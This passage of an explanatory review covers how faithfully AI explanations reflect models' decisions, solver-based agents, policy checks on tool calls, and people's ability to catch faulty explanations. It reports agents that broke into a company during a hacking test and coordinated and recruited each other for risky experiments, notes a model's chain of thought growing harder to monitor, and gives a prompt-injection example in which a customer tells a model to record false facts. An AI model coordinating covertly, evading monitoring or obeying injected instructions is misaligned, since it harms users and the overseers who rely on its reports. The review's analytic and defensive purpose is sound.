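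Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering medicine, business and moral dilemmas. They averaged the results over five predictors. Every model had a positive overall gain, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models did better in some families, but not among the commercial models.

An explanation could help the predictors for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Without explanations, they too often expected the model to change its answer, and a confident justification of the first answer might correct that bias regardless of which model wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. For Gemma 3, the gain was 35.0% with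 its own explanations and 33.2% with the replacements. Models' own explanations helped more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

This comparison supports a weaker claim than the headline figures do. Most of the gain remains when the explanations come from an outside model that has the case and the answer but no information about how the original model reached it. Self-explanations have a small but consistent advantage, even when the outside model is generally stronger. That advantage is the best evidence here that self-explanations contain something about the model that its answer alone doesn't reveal.

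Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, faced a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The average gain on moral dilemmas was only 6.0%, and for Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%, meaning that model's explanations made its moral choices harder to predict.

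The test is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because a correct prediction can rest on the wrong reason. Some errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor who knew the model's most frequent answer to every question would have had a gain of only 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%.

### Do models have access to their own reasons?

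In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that a language model's self-explanations describe how it reached its answers. A model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, and they argue that it has no access to the process behind its earlier output. Asking a model to explain a decision can also change that decision. And because models tend to agree with users, their explanations are convincing even when the answer is wrong.

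They also criticize the usual tests because a language model can answer differently when the same question is repeated or a comma is removed. If the vehicle's model brakes in only 80% of identical situations, we learn little about whether the wet road mattered from seeing its action change once when the road is dry. The objection is good, but it weakens evidence against faithfulness as much as evidence for it. Repeating each condition many times, as Du and colleagues did, largely solves the problem.

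The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found counts against the claim that models have no access at all to their own reasoning, and they call it evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Part of the advantage could come from the thinking section, which the model can reread, but the Gemma models had no such section and still did better with their own explanations. The advantage could also arise without access to the original reasoning, because a model has the same tendencies when it explains a decision as when it makes one. If it associates age with heart disease, it will probably mention age in an explanation even if it works the reason out afresh.

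The case for trusting a chain of thought depends on whether the model needs the text to do the task. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it writes the next token. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that some tasks can need more steps than this, such as a search whose length depends on what turns up along the way. The model can continue for as long as the task requires by writing intermediate results and reading them again. In an idealized mathematical setting, a model that may write t tokens can carry out any computation of t steps.

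If a task is too hard to do without writing, what the model writes must contain part of the computation. Du and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues and by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Du and colleagues' own data are consistent with this. Responses to difficult competition problems almost always contained a consequential step, while responses to easier problems did so less often. On this view, an observer can learn a lot about how the model approached a hard task from its chain of thought, even if the chain leaves out some influences.

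Li and colleagues' results complicate this view. Across 35 combinations of model and task, the timing of the text tended to match the internal answer less well where writing improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). Much of this correlation came from one set of planning problems, and a rank-based version wasn't statistically significant, so it is not strong evidence against the view. The scrambled solutions are a clearer warning, because those models needed the text they wrote but nobody could have read the computation from it.

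The two positions are largely compatible, because Herrewijnen and colleagues' main argument applies best to explanations requested after the answer, while the argument from difficulty applies only to text written before it. The argument from difficulty also doesn't cover easy decisions. A model probably doesn't need written steps to brake for a pedestrian directly ahead, so what it writes first may have nothing to do with the braking. A plan for a long journey is more likely to depend on what the model wrote while making it.

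### Agents that use tools

Young, Hao, Li, Du, Mayne and their colleagues all tested models on questions with short answers. An agent that uses tools may take hundreds of actions, and a misleading reason early on can affect many later actions. Investigators can also compare the agent's text with its tool calls. If the agent writes that it checked the weather before choosing a route, they can use the log to check whether it made the request, but not whether the result influenced the choice.

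Investigators have already relied on such texts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Researchers from two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, then read the agents' raw chains of thought. According to Puduppully and colleagues, the researchers reported coordination between agents, attempts to recruit others for risky experiments, and a passage in which an agent considered giving up its own success for the group. Such passages are useful evidence, especially when the agent's later actions match them, but the experiments with hints suggest that the absence of a suspicious passage is much weaker evidence.

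Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable if someone reading it can detect a given behavior, such as an attempt to cheat. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. If the vehicle's model writes "nobody is watching, so I can ignore the speed limit", a monitor can raise an alarm even if the text misstates the rest of the model's reasoning. Young notes that monitorability can change with training, because rewards that depend only on the final answer give a model no direct incentive to keep its chain of thought readable or complete.

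In September 2026, OpenAI said that the chain of thought of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. None of the five studies tested that model. Hint words appeared only in the thinking section in a fifth of one model's responses and in almost all of another's, so monitors would need to test each new model before relying on what it writes.

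## Language-model agents whose decisions are derived by a solver

A language model's written reasons may not be what produced its action, so some developers use the model only to translate rules and cases from ordinary language into logic. A solver then derives the decision. The derivation itself explains the decision, but even a correct derivation can give a wrong decision if the model mistranslates a rule or case.

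### From a refund policy to a proof

Autonomous Trustworthy Agents (ATA), a design from October 2025, works in two phases. In the first, a language model turns a rule document, such as the terms of an insurance contract, into a formal knowledge base that people can read and correct. In the second, a language model translates each new case into facts, and a solver applies the rules to those facts to decide the case.

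Suppose a shop's policy contains the sentence "You can get a refund if you return an item within 30 days and have the receipt, unless you have opened it." The language model first defines a vocabulary of predicates, here on_time, receipt, opened and refund. It then writes the rule

for every item x: on_time(x) ∧ receipt(x) ∧ ¬opened(x) ⇒ refund(x).

A customer now writes that she bought headphones on 3 March, is returning them on 20 March with the receipt, and never broke the seal. The language model goes through the message one predicate at a time and records three facts about the headphones, h:

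on_time(h), receipt(h), ¬opened(h).

The model has already made a small judgment here, because it had to work out that 17 days is within the limit.

To check whether the refund is due, the solver assumes the opposite, ¬refund(h), and looks for a contradiction. The three facts satisfy every condition of the rule, so refund(h) must be true, which contradicts the assumption and proves that the refund is due. The solver can also return an unsatisfiable core, a set of statements that is enough to produce the contradiction. Here the core contains the rule and the three facts, and each can link back to the sentence it came from. The core resembles a sufficient reason, since no further fact about the headphones could overturn the proof. Developers can have the agent call in a person whenever a core contains a sensitive predicate, such as one for a serious injury.

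ATA handles refusals differently. If the customer doesn't mention the seal, the solver finds a situation that fits everything it has received, in which the headphones are open and no refund is due. ATA then refuses the claim and gives this situation as the explanation. But the rule specifies only when a refund is due, so failing to prove the claim doesn't prove that the policy excludes it. A good explanation would show the customer which fact was missing.

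### Insurance claims with and without human correction

The ATA experiments used claims for travel, electronics and dental insurance, with contracts of 20 to 50 pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rules, and in the main experiment Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the claims. The baselines were language models that read the contract and the claim and produced the decisions directly. The table shows accuracy on the travel claims with four models.

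| Language model | Deciding alone | In ATA | In ATA, with corrected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 72.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 70.6% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.5% | 70.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5 | 68.8% | 70.6% | 84.7% |

Without human correction, the solver does not always help. It improved the results of three of the models on travel claims, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did better alone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ATA did about as well as the model alone on electronics claims (74.0% vs. 73.1%) and slightly worse on dental claims (88.6% vs. 91.5%). The models date from 2025, so the results may differ with current ones.

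The test set also seems to have been smaller than the 130 travel claims the developers describe. ATA scored 72.94% in every run, but 94 correct decisions out of 130 would be 72.31% and 95 would be 73.08%. The score fits 62 out of 85, which would make ATA's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own about six claims.

Correcting the formal rules made a much larger difference. The developers compared each clause of the travel contract with its formula, without looking at the test claims. Adding missing clauses raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, adding missing predicates by 4.8, and redefining ambiguous predicates by 4.7. Together these corrections removed slightly more than half of the wrong decisions, so mistakes in the rules had caused at least that many.

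This is good evidence that a formal knowledge base is worth correcting, but the language models working alone had no comparable human help, such as clearer definitions added to their instructions. The developers made the corrections themselves, and other people may find this harder. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to formal rules about who may access data. On the hardest part of the task, participants were right 39% of the time without a tool that summarized in words what the rules allowed, and 93% of the time with it.

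### How far determinism and immunity go

ATA's developers describe it as perfectly deterministic and inherently immune to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to a language model in its input. Both claims are true of the derivation, because the same facts and rules always lead to the same decision, and the solver doesn't process the customer's message, so it can't follow instructions hidden there.

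The agent includes the translation into facts as well as the solver. ATA's accuracy didn't vary when the developers repeated the test with the model's randomness set to zero. But Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding alone, with its reasoning turned off, also showed no variation on electronics and dental claims, so ATA's consistency can't be attributed entirely to the solver. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual decisions change, if as many become right as become wrong. When the developers paraphrased the travel claims, the standard deviation of ATA's accuracy rose only to 0.15 points, which suggests that the translation is stable but not strictly deterministic.

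The claim of immunity rests on the system's design rather than on attack experiments. The model that reads the message can only fill in predicates from a fixed list, so an attacker can't add a rule such as "always pay". The developers acknowledge that an attacker might still alter the facts. For example, a dishonest customer could describe opened headphones and then tell the model to record them as sealed. If the model obeys, the solver will correctly prove from this false fact that the refund is due.

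A customer can also exploit contradictory facts. Suppose the model records both opened(h) and ¬opened(h) because the message contains both claims. The solver then finds a contradiction whatever it assumes, so it can "prove" any goal, including the refund. An implementation has to check that the facts are consistent before it tests the goal. It is also safer to take facts like the purchase date from a source the customer can't edit, such as the shop's database. If the customer lies about the seal, even a perfect translation of the message gives the solver a false fact.

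### One mistranslated "unless"

The main weakness of this approach is the translation gap, the difference between what a text means and what its formal version states. Suppose the language model misreads the exception and writes

on_time(x) ∧ receipt(x) ∧ opened(x) ⇒ refund(x).

The shop now refuses a refund for sealed headphones and pays one for opened headphones. The solver's proof for an opened pair is valid, and it is a faithful explanation because this rule produced the decision. But the decision is the opposite of what the policy requires.

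A reader of the proof would probably notice this mistake, since "because you opened them" is a strange reason for a refund. If the model had dropped the exception, the explanation would be "because you returned them on time and have the receipt". That sounds reasonable, so a reader would have to compare it with the original policy to see that the exception is missing.

A solver can detect some translation errors on its own. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) found that the two most common errors in translations by a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, were predicates with the wrong number of arguments and symbols in the wrong place. A solver rejects such formulas because it can't parse them. The inverted "unless" is harder to catch because the formula is well formed. The same study found that models were more accurate when they reasoned in ordinary language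 than when they translated problems for a solver.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) looked for such errors in translations of 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A language model translated each rule into logic, then the formula back into English, then the English into logic again. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. Without repairs, they were equivalent for only 44.7% of the traffic rules with Claude Opus 4.6 and 61.3% with GPT-5.2, and for 62.3% and 67.1% of the wildlife rules, respectively.

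These aren't exact error rates. A rule can fail even if the first formula was right, because of a mistake in translating it back into English. A rule can also pass with a wrong formula. If the first translation of the refund rule omits the receipt, the English version and the second formula will omit it too, so the two formulas will agree even though both differ from the policy.

Amrollahi and colleagues also had a language model find and repair the faulty step, in up to three rounds. This raised the share of rules that passed to between 78.9% and 85.7%. When Claude diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, the share rose to 90.7% for traffic rules and 94.7% for wildlife rules. However, the repairs are meant to make the formulas agree, so a higher pass rate doesn't guarantee a better translation. A separate language model compared the original rules with their English reconstructions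 and judged that about 16% of the rules that passed had still changed in meaning. That figure is rough because the model is unreliable on legal text.

Four problems recurred among the rules that repair failed to fix: exceptions, complicated combinations of "and" and "or", numerical limits that depend on another condition, and missing vocabulary. The translation back into English turned an exception into a positive statement, and the next formula then reversed its meaning. When vocabulary is missing, a model that has no predicate for "opened" must leave out the exception or use a similar predicate, such as "damaged". *NeuroSTAR* (2026) also identifies missing vocabulary as the main obstacle to formalizing driving law.

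Sometimes the text has no single correct translation. In the refund policy, "opened" could refer to the outer box or to the sealed bag inside it. Before testing its own method, *NeuroSTAR* removed 48.43% of the examples in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) chooses a translation that errs in a known direction. If the shop pays only when the outer box is sealed, it never pays a refund that the policy excludes, whichever reading is right. Checking only the inner bag could lead it to pay an excluded refund.

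Their method collects several candidate formulas and has a solver arrange them from strict to lenient. The method starts with strict formulas and moves to a more lenient one only if a language model judges that the additional cases also comply with the original sentence. If the model wrongly rejects those cases, the rule stays stricter than necessary, and a violation can get through only if the model wrongly accepts them. On 20 security requirements for Amazon's cloud services, experts found the chosen formula safe every time. Picking the most common group of equivalent formulas gave an unsafe result in 5 of the 20 cases. When the language model judged each candidate separately, without the ordering, the result was also unsafe in 25% of cases, and in another 30% the model rejected every candidate.

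The guarantee still depends on the language model never answering yes wrongly. Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices in a further 152 cases, and there may have been more because they inspected only those that another language model had flagged. A strict rule can also deny a customer a refund she is entitled to, for example when the inner bag is unopened.

### Rules that allow or block tool calls

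A lighter use of logic lets the language model decide but checks each action before it takes effect. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a product that does this. Its rules run outside the agent's code, and a gateway intercepts every tool call the agent makes. According to AWS, the gateway blocks all calls by default, and the rules permit particular calls under particular conditions.

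Developers write the rules in Cedar, a language for permissions. Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example rule that permits a refund tool only if the user has the role "refund-agent" and the amount is below 200. The role comes from the user's login and the amount is a number in the request, so no language model has to interpret a customer's message. This avoids much of the translation gap at run time. But the rule checks less than ATA does. It doesn't test whether the headphones were sealed, and an agent could pay out 570 in three refunds of 190.

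The gap can reappear when developers write the rules, because they can describe the rules in plain English and have a language model produce the Cedar code. AWS says that automated reasoning then flags rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. A solver can prove that no request could ever satisfy a rule, but it can't determine from the code alone whether a rule is too permissive, because that depends on what the developer wanted.

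Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tested a similar approach at Sondera, a company that develops such controls. Their policy had 88 rules for agents that work with medical records, and other researchers had already written controls by hand for 23 of them. A language model translated the policy into Cedar, and the team added rules from the earlier system's code. They then applied the Cedar rules to recorded runs. Among 300 ordinary runs that had already passed through the hand-written controls, 86 included an attempt to change a record, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of those 86.

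Mondl and colleagues treat this as evidence of broader coverage, but they measured only how much the rules enforce. They did not measure whether the agent could still do its job, and a rule that blocked every change would have scored 86 out of 86. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before a change. If the recorded agents had no reason to do either, those rules would block correct changes as well as dangerous ones. The Cedar rules also blocked 82 runs in which the agent attempted no change, although the paper describes such runs as impossible to block.

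Cedar rules don't store earlier requests, so a rule about the order of actions needs extra information about the run, which Mondl and colleagues plan to add. Like a safety shield, a rule engine explains only the actions it blocks, not the agent's own choices.

Amazon also sells a service that checks what a language model writes. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can return opened headphones, the service translates that statement into logic several times, compares the translations, and tests the statement against the shop's policy, which is also expressed in logic. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) claim a soundness above 99%, meaning the service almost never accepts a statement that doesn't follow from the policy. Amazon obtained this result on its own benchmarks, and soundness doesn't measure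 how many correct statements the service rejects.

### A valid chain of thought may not be the real one

Solvers can also check a chain of thought one step at a time. *VeriCoT* (Feng et al., 2026) translates each step into a logical formula and uses the solver Z3 to test whether the step follows from earlier steps and from premises found in the question or source document. The chain is valid if a consistent set of such premises implies every step. On logical, legal and biomedical questions, validity strongly predicted a correct final answer.

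A logically valid explanation doesn't show that the model reached its answer by the steps it gives. Suppose a language model decides refund requests by itself and refuses anyone who writes in broken English. A customer who writes that way returns headphones after 40 days, and the model explains that the limit is 30 days, so no refund is due. A solver will confirm every step, because the policy does exclude this refund. But the model would also have refused her after 20 days, which an intervention test that changed only the date would reveal.

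A chain can also be faithful without being valid. If the model misreads 20 days as 40 and refuses for that reason, a chain that mentions 40 days gives the real reason for the refusal, but the solver rejects it because 40 isn't in the message. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) describes a different mismatch, in which a model writes that 2 + 3 = 23 but then compares 6 with 5 in the next line, so it has corrected the sum without writing the correction down.

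In ATA, a valid derivation is also faithful to the decision, because the solver's derivation produces the decision. When a solver only checks text that a language model has written, the text can have one property without the other. Some researchers use "faithful" for both. For example, *SymDiag* (2026) calls a chain faithful if all its steps pass a symbolic check, which tests whether the argument holds, not whether the model used it.

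Training can also make a model more accurate while its written arguments reveal less of what it relied on. Liu and colleagues measure this hidden dependence by comparing a model's written argument with the text it relied on. When they fine-tuned a small model on mathematics problems, standard fine-tuning raised its accuracy on one set from 75.7% to 78.2%, but the hidden share of its dependence also rose, from 17.3% to 19.8%. Fine-tuning designed to reduce that share lowered it only to 19.7% when used on its own.

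Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, try to combine the two properties. Their method estimates which facts in the source text the model relied on when it wrote each step. A solver and a language model then check whether the whole text supports the step, and whether those facts support it. A further score measures whether the step helps reach the answer. Suppose the refund model would have written "the return was late" even if the message had contained no date. The message supports the step, but the model didn't rely on the date, so the step should fail the second check.

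Pramanik and colleagues report that their check did better than several existing faithfulness tests on three sets of questions. It is closer to an intervention test than a check of validity alone, but it depends on a correct translation and a good estimate of what the model used. It also tests for reliance on stated facts, so it could miss the influence of the customer's broken English, which is part of how she wrote and not a fact in her message.

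## What people can do with formal explanations

A solver can check a derivation without anyone reading it, but people have to read an explanation to foresee an agent's mistakes, correct its rules or overrule it. Researchers often assume that an explanation's form makes these things possible. Saulières, for example, classes a policy as inherently understandable if it is "interpretable by its form", as a set of rules or an equation is. Experiments with participants have tested this assumption, with mixed results.

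### Four measures

Most of these experiments use one or more of four measures:

- Prediction accuracy is how often a person correctly predicts what the agent will do.
- Time taken is how long a person needs to finish a task with the explanation.
- Errors found is the share of faulty decisions or rules that a person recognizes as faulty.
- Over-reliance is how often a person follows the agent when it is wrong.

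High overall accuracy can hide a failure to find errors and a tendency to trust wrong decisions. Suppose an engineer reviews 100 of the vehicle's decisions, 10 of which are wrong, and approves all 100. Her verdicts are 90% correct, but she has found no errors and has trusted the vehicle every time it was wrong.

### Predicting what an agent will do

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied an agent that gathers materials in the game Minecraft while a human partner builds a house. Two decision trees, each with only four leaves, controlled the agent. One inferred what the human was doing, and the other used this to choose the agent's action. The researchers wrote the trees by hand, so the trees were the agent's policy and not a surrogate for it.

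In the first experiment, 48 people watched three episodes of about ten minutes each. One episode had no explanation, one had a short status line with the trees' current outputs, and one showed the trees with the active path highlighted. Each episode stopped every two minutes for multiple-choice questions. Neither explanation helped people say what was happening in the game, which they could already see. Both helped them understand how the agent was deciding, but only the trees clearly improved their predictions of what it would do next. People can therefore use an exact explanation, at least when each tree has three tests. A tree with 769 nodes, like the Pong player's, would be much harder to use.

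Even an exact explanation doesn't help everyone. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people a series of curves and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or B. The AI's choice depended on whether one stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. One group saw heatmaps that highlighted exactly that stretch, while the other groups saw heatmaps shifted sideways so that they covered only part of it. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback and then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

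| Overlap with the right stretch | Average prediction accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With exact heatmaps, some participants predicted very well while others did hardly better than chance. The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap. Some people predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern, so good predictions don't prove that someone understood the rule.

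Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their own accuracy only in the group with exact heatmaps. Asking people whether they understood is therefore least informative when the explanation is faulty. These results may not carry over to rules. A heatmap shows people where to look, but they still have to work out what to look for, whereas a rule such as "class A if the stretch contains a peak" would have given participants the answer.

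### Working beside the agent

Predicting an agent's actions is only useful if people have time to do it. In their second experiment, Paleja and colleagues had 30 people build the house with the agent and measured how long it took. Each person played three rounds, one with no explanation, one with the status line and one with the trees. Everyone had at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, but some built much faster alone than others did, so the researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices.

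Novices finished faster with the status line than with no explanation or with the trees. Experts were slower with explanations than without. The researchers suggest that reading the explanations took attention away from building, and that experts could already anticipate a helpful agent. This seems likely, since experts who saw both trees were also slower than those who saw only the tree that determined the agent's actions. However, the groups were small, and the researchers divided participants only after seeing their building times, so the finding needs repeating.

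Participants believed they were playing with three different agents, but the agent's program was the same in every round. They rated it as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed its trees. A developer who relied on these ratings would have chosen to display the trees, even though they didn't help either group build faster.

Team scores can also be misleading, because an agent may score well without much cooperation. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) found in a case study of earlier work that high scores typically came from the machine acting independently. It proposes letting people edit an AI teammate's decision tree through a graphical interface so they can adapt the agent to their own strategy.

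### Finding the fault in a specification

Before approving a specification, a person has to judge whether it rules out everything dangerous. Suppose the vehicle's specification is

F[0,30] (at destination) ∧ G[0,20] (distance > 2).

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numbers and time limits to "eventually" (F) and "always" (G). One STL specification requires a vehicle to arrive within 30 seconds and stay more than 2 metres from every object for the first 20 seconds. Many safe drives satisfy it, but so does a drive in which the vehicle scrapes a parked car after 25 seconds and still arrives on time. A reader who imagines only one safe drive will miss that the specification doesn't guarantee safety.

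Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people a task of this kind. In a game of capture the flag on a grid, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification, and judged whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan satisfying it would win, whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether it allowed blue to lose. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants first practiced with feedback, and they earned money for each correct answer.

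Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about the dangerous ones, which allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for a single winning plan instead of considering all the plans the specification allowed.

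People preferred English text to formulas but did no better with it, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the poor results. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were very confident in their answers, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In *STL*, a follow-up with almost the same title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether active learning would help people check specifications. They report an average accuracy of 65%, with no significant difference between participants who had no active learning, those who had it, and those who had it with feedback.

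Programmers show a similar bias when they review code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) studies assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function's output is right. In one example, a function determines whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. A language model wrote an assertion that compares only numbers with different values, when it should compare numbers at different positions. For the list 2, 2 and a threshold of 1, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion has no pair to compare and rejects the result.

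Eighty-six programmers each judged whether ten assertions were correct. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. English comments on some of the assertions gave no overall benefit. Inaccurate comments led to worse judgments than exact ones and raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 without a comment.

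People without training in logic can do well on other tasks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), such participants used an interface to read and write temporal-logic queries about how an agent drives among other cars. Most of their errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring constraints on the agent's behavior. Asking an agent for examples of a behavior is probably easier than judging whether a formula excludes every bad case.

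Showing people what a formula allows is a promising way to help with the harder task. In the study by Vatsa and colleagues, people reviewed data-access rules far more accurately when a tool summarized the rules' effects in words. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to a specification. They also recommend asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that they have less reason to simply approve the one they are shown. For the vehicle, a solver could search for a drive that satisfies the formula but still ends in a collision. Most people would understand the problem immediately if they saw the vehicle scrape the parked car.

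### Accepting wrong advice

An explanation should also help people recognize when to overrule an agent. Many studies have found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in the studies they reviewed was much more accurate than people, so agreeing with it more often was bound to help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87.0% alone.

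Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases in which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. The explanations were highlights of influential words for the reviews and short arguments written by a person for the test questions.

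On the beer reviews, the AI scored 84% and people alone scored 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw the highlighted words scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve scores over showing the confidence on any of the three tasks.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, but the averages don't show this change. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If an explanation persuades someone to accept one more correct recommendation and one more incorrect one, their total score stays the same while over-reliance increases. For book reviews, however, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes.

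The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with its uncertain recommendations, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. None of these explanations was formal, so the study doesn't show how people respond to proofs. But a valid proof based on a mistranslated rule could also lead people to accept a wrong decision by giving them a plausible reason for it.

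### Readable rules that mislead

The bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani shows that unfaithful rules can be just as persuasive as faithful ones. Most of the law students who saw a surrogate that left out race and gender would have deployed the classifier, although the classifier used both.

The researchers designed the misleading rules to appeal to their readers. They first asked 47 law students which features a bail decision should and shouldn't use. Race and gender were the clearest choices to exclude, while earlier jail terms and missed court dates were the most popular to include. An algorithm then searched for rules that agreed with the classifier, left out the unwanted features and included the popular ones. It also favored short rules that rarely overlapped, which made the misleading explanation easy to read.

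Another surrogate left out all four features, and 70% of the students who saw it would still have deployed the classifier. When the surrogate included jail terms and missed court dates but left out race and gender, 88% would have deployed it. Leaving out race and gender therefore probably had the larger effect. The researchers had told every participant that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning didn't prevent the misplaced trust.

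The rules were clear but described the classifier wrongly, so better reading skills wouldn't have helped, though being able to ask questions might have. Six other law students used a tool that could produce different explanations on request, for example by showing how the classifier treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the classifier. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the remedy makes sense because readers who choose the questions can ask about what a developer left out, provided they think to ask.

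### Should explanations aim to be plausible?

These results support the view that developers shouldn't try to make explanations plausible at all, which goes further than the warning against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. If developers select explanations that people find convincing, they will also get convincing explanations of wrong decisions. A good explanation of a wrong decision should look bad, as "it braked because the road was wet" does.

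An explanation that nobody understands, such as a printout of a network's weights, is useless for oversight. The STL experiments show that people can fail to understand even a short, exact specification.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) accept part of this reply. They argue that faithfulness is not enough, because people can misinterpret a faithful explanation. They studied text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers usually call the highlights faithful because the predictor has no other input.

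A similar vehicle could give a misleading explanation. Its selector passes a single feature to its predictor, which chooses the action from that feature alone. During training, the two parts could develop a code in which passing on the distance means "brake" and passing on the state of the road means "keep the speed". The vehicle then brakes whenever the predictor receives a distance, whether it is 6 metres or 60. "It braked because of the distance ahead" is true in the sense that the predictor received only the distance, but a passenger will take it to mean that something was close, which may be false.

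Jacovi and Goldberg call such cases Trojan explanations. To test whether these could occur in practice, they trained another model to guess a classifier's decision from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On one set of film reviews, it guessed correctly 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nothing in the classifier's design prevented it from using a code of this kind, but the result doesn't prove that it did.

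A proposed standard called aligned faithfulness requires an explanation to be true as people will understand it. This largely resolves the dispute, because being easy to understand is different from being convincing. Developers should make explanations easy to understand correctly, and they can test this by checking whether people find planted faults and reject wrong decisions. Satisfaction ratings don't measure either ability.

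### Measuring simulatability without participants

Few researchers test explanations with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that only 128, or 0.7%, included some form of human study. Their keyword search may have missed some, but the true share is probably still very small.

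Testing simulatability with people is expensive, so researchers look for measures that need no participants. The simplest is size, such as the number of nodes in a tree, which also gives a rough idea of how long the tree takes to read. Some evidence supports using size: Lakkaraju and Bastani cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people simulated longer explanations less accurately. Kohler and colleagues propose measuring how long a computer takes to calculate a policy's action and how much memory the policy needs. The idea is that if a policy takes less work for a computer, it should also be easier for a person to work through.

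In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, however, neither the number of symbols in a specification nor its depth of nesting significantly predicted whether people judged it correctly. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. There was a slight trend towards more errors with more complex specifications, and a wider range of sizes might have produced a clearer effect.

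In the vehicle's specification, changing G[0,20] to G[0,30] closes the gap in which a collision could happen but leaves the number of symbols the same, so any measure based on size gives both versions the same score. Yet people are much more likely to misjudge the faulty G[0,20] version if they have the same bias towards approval as Siu and colleagues' participants.

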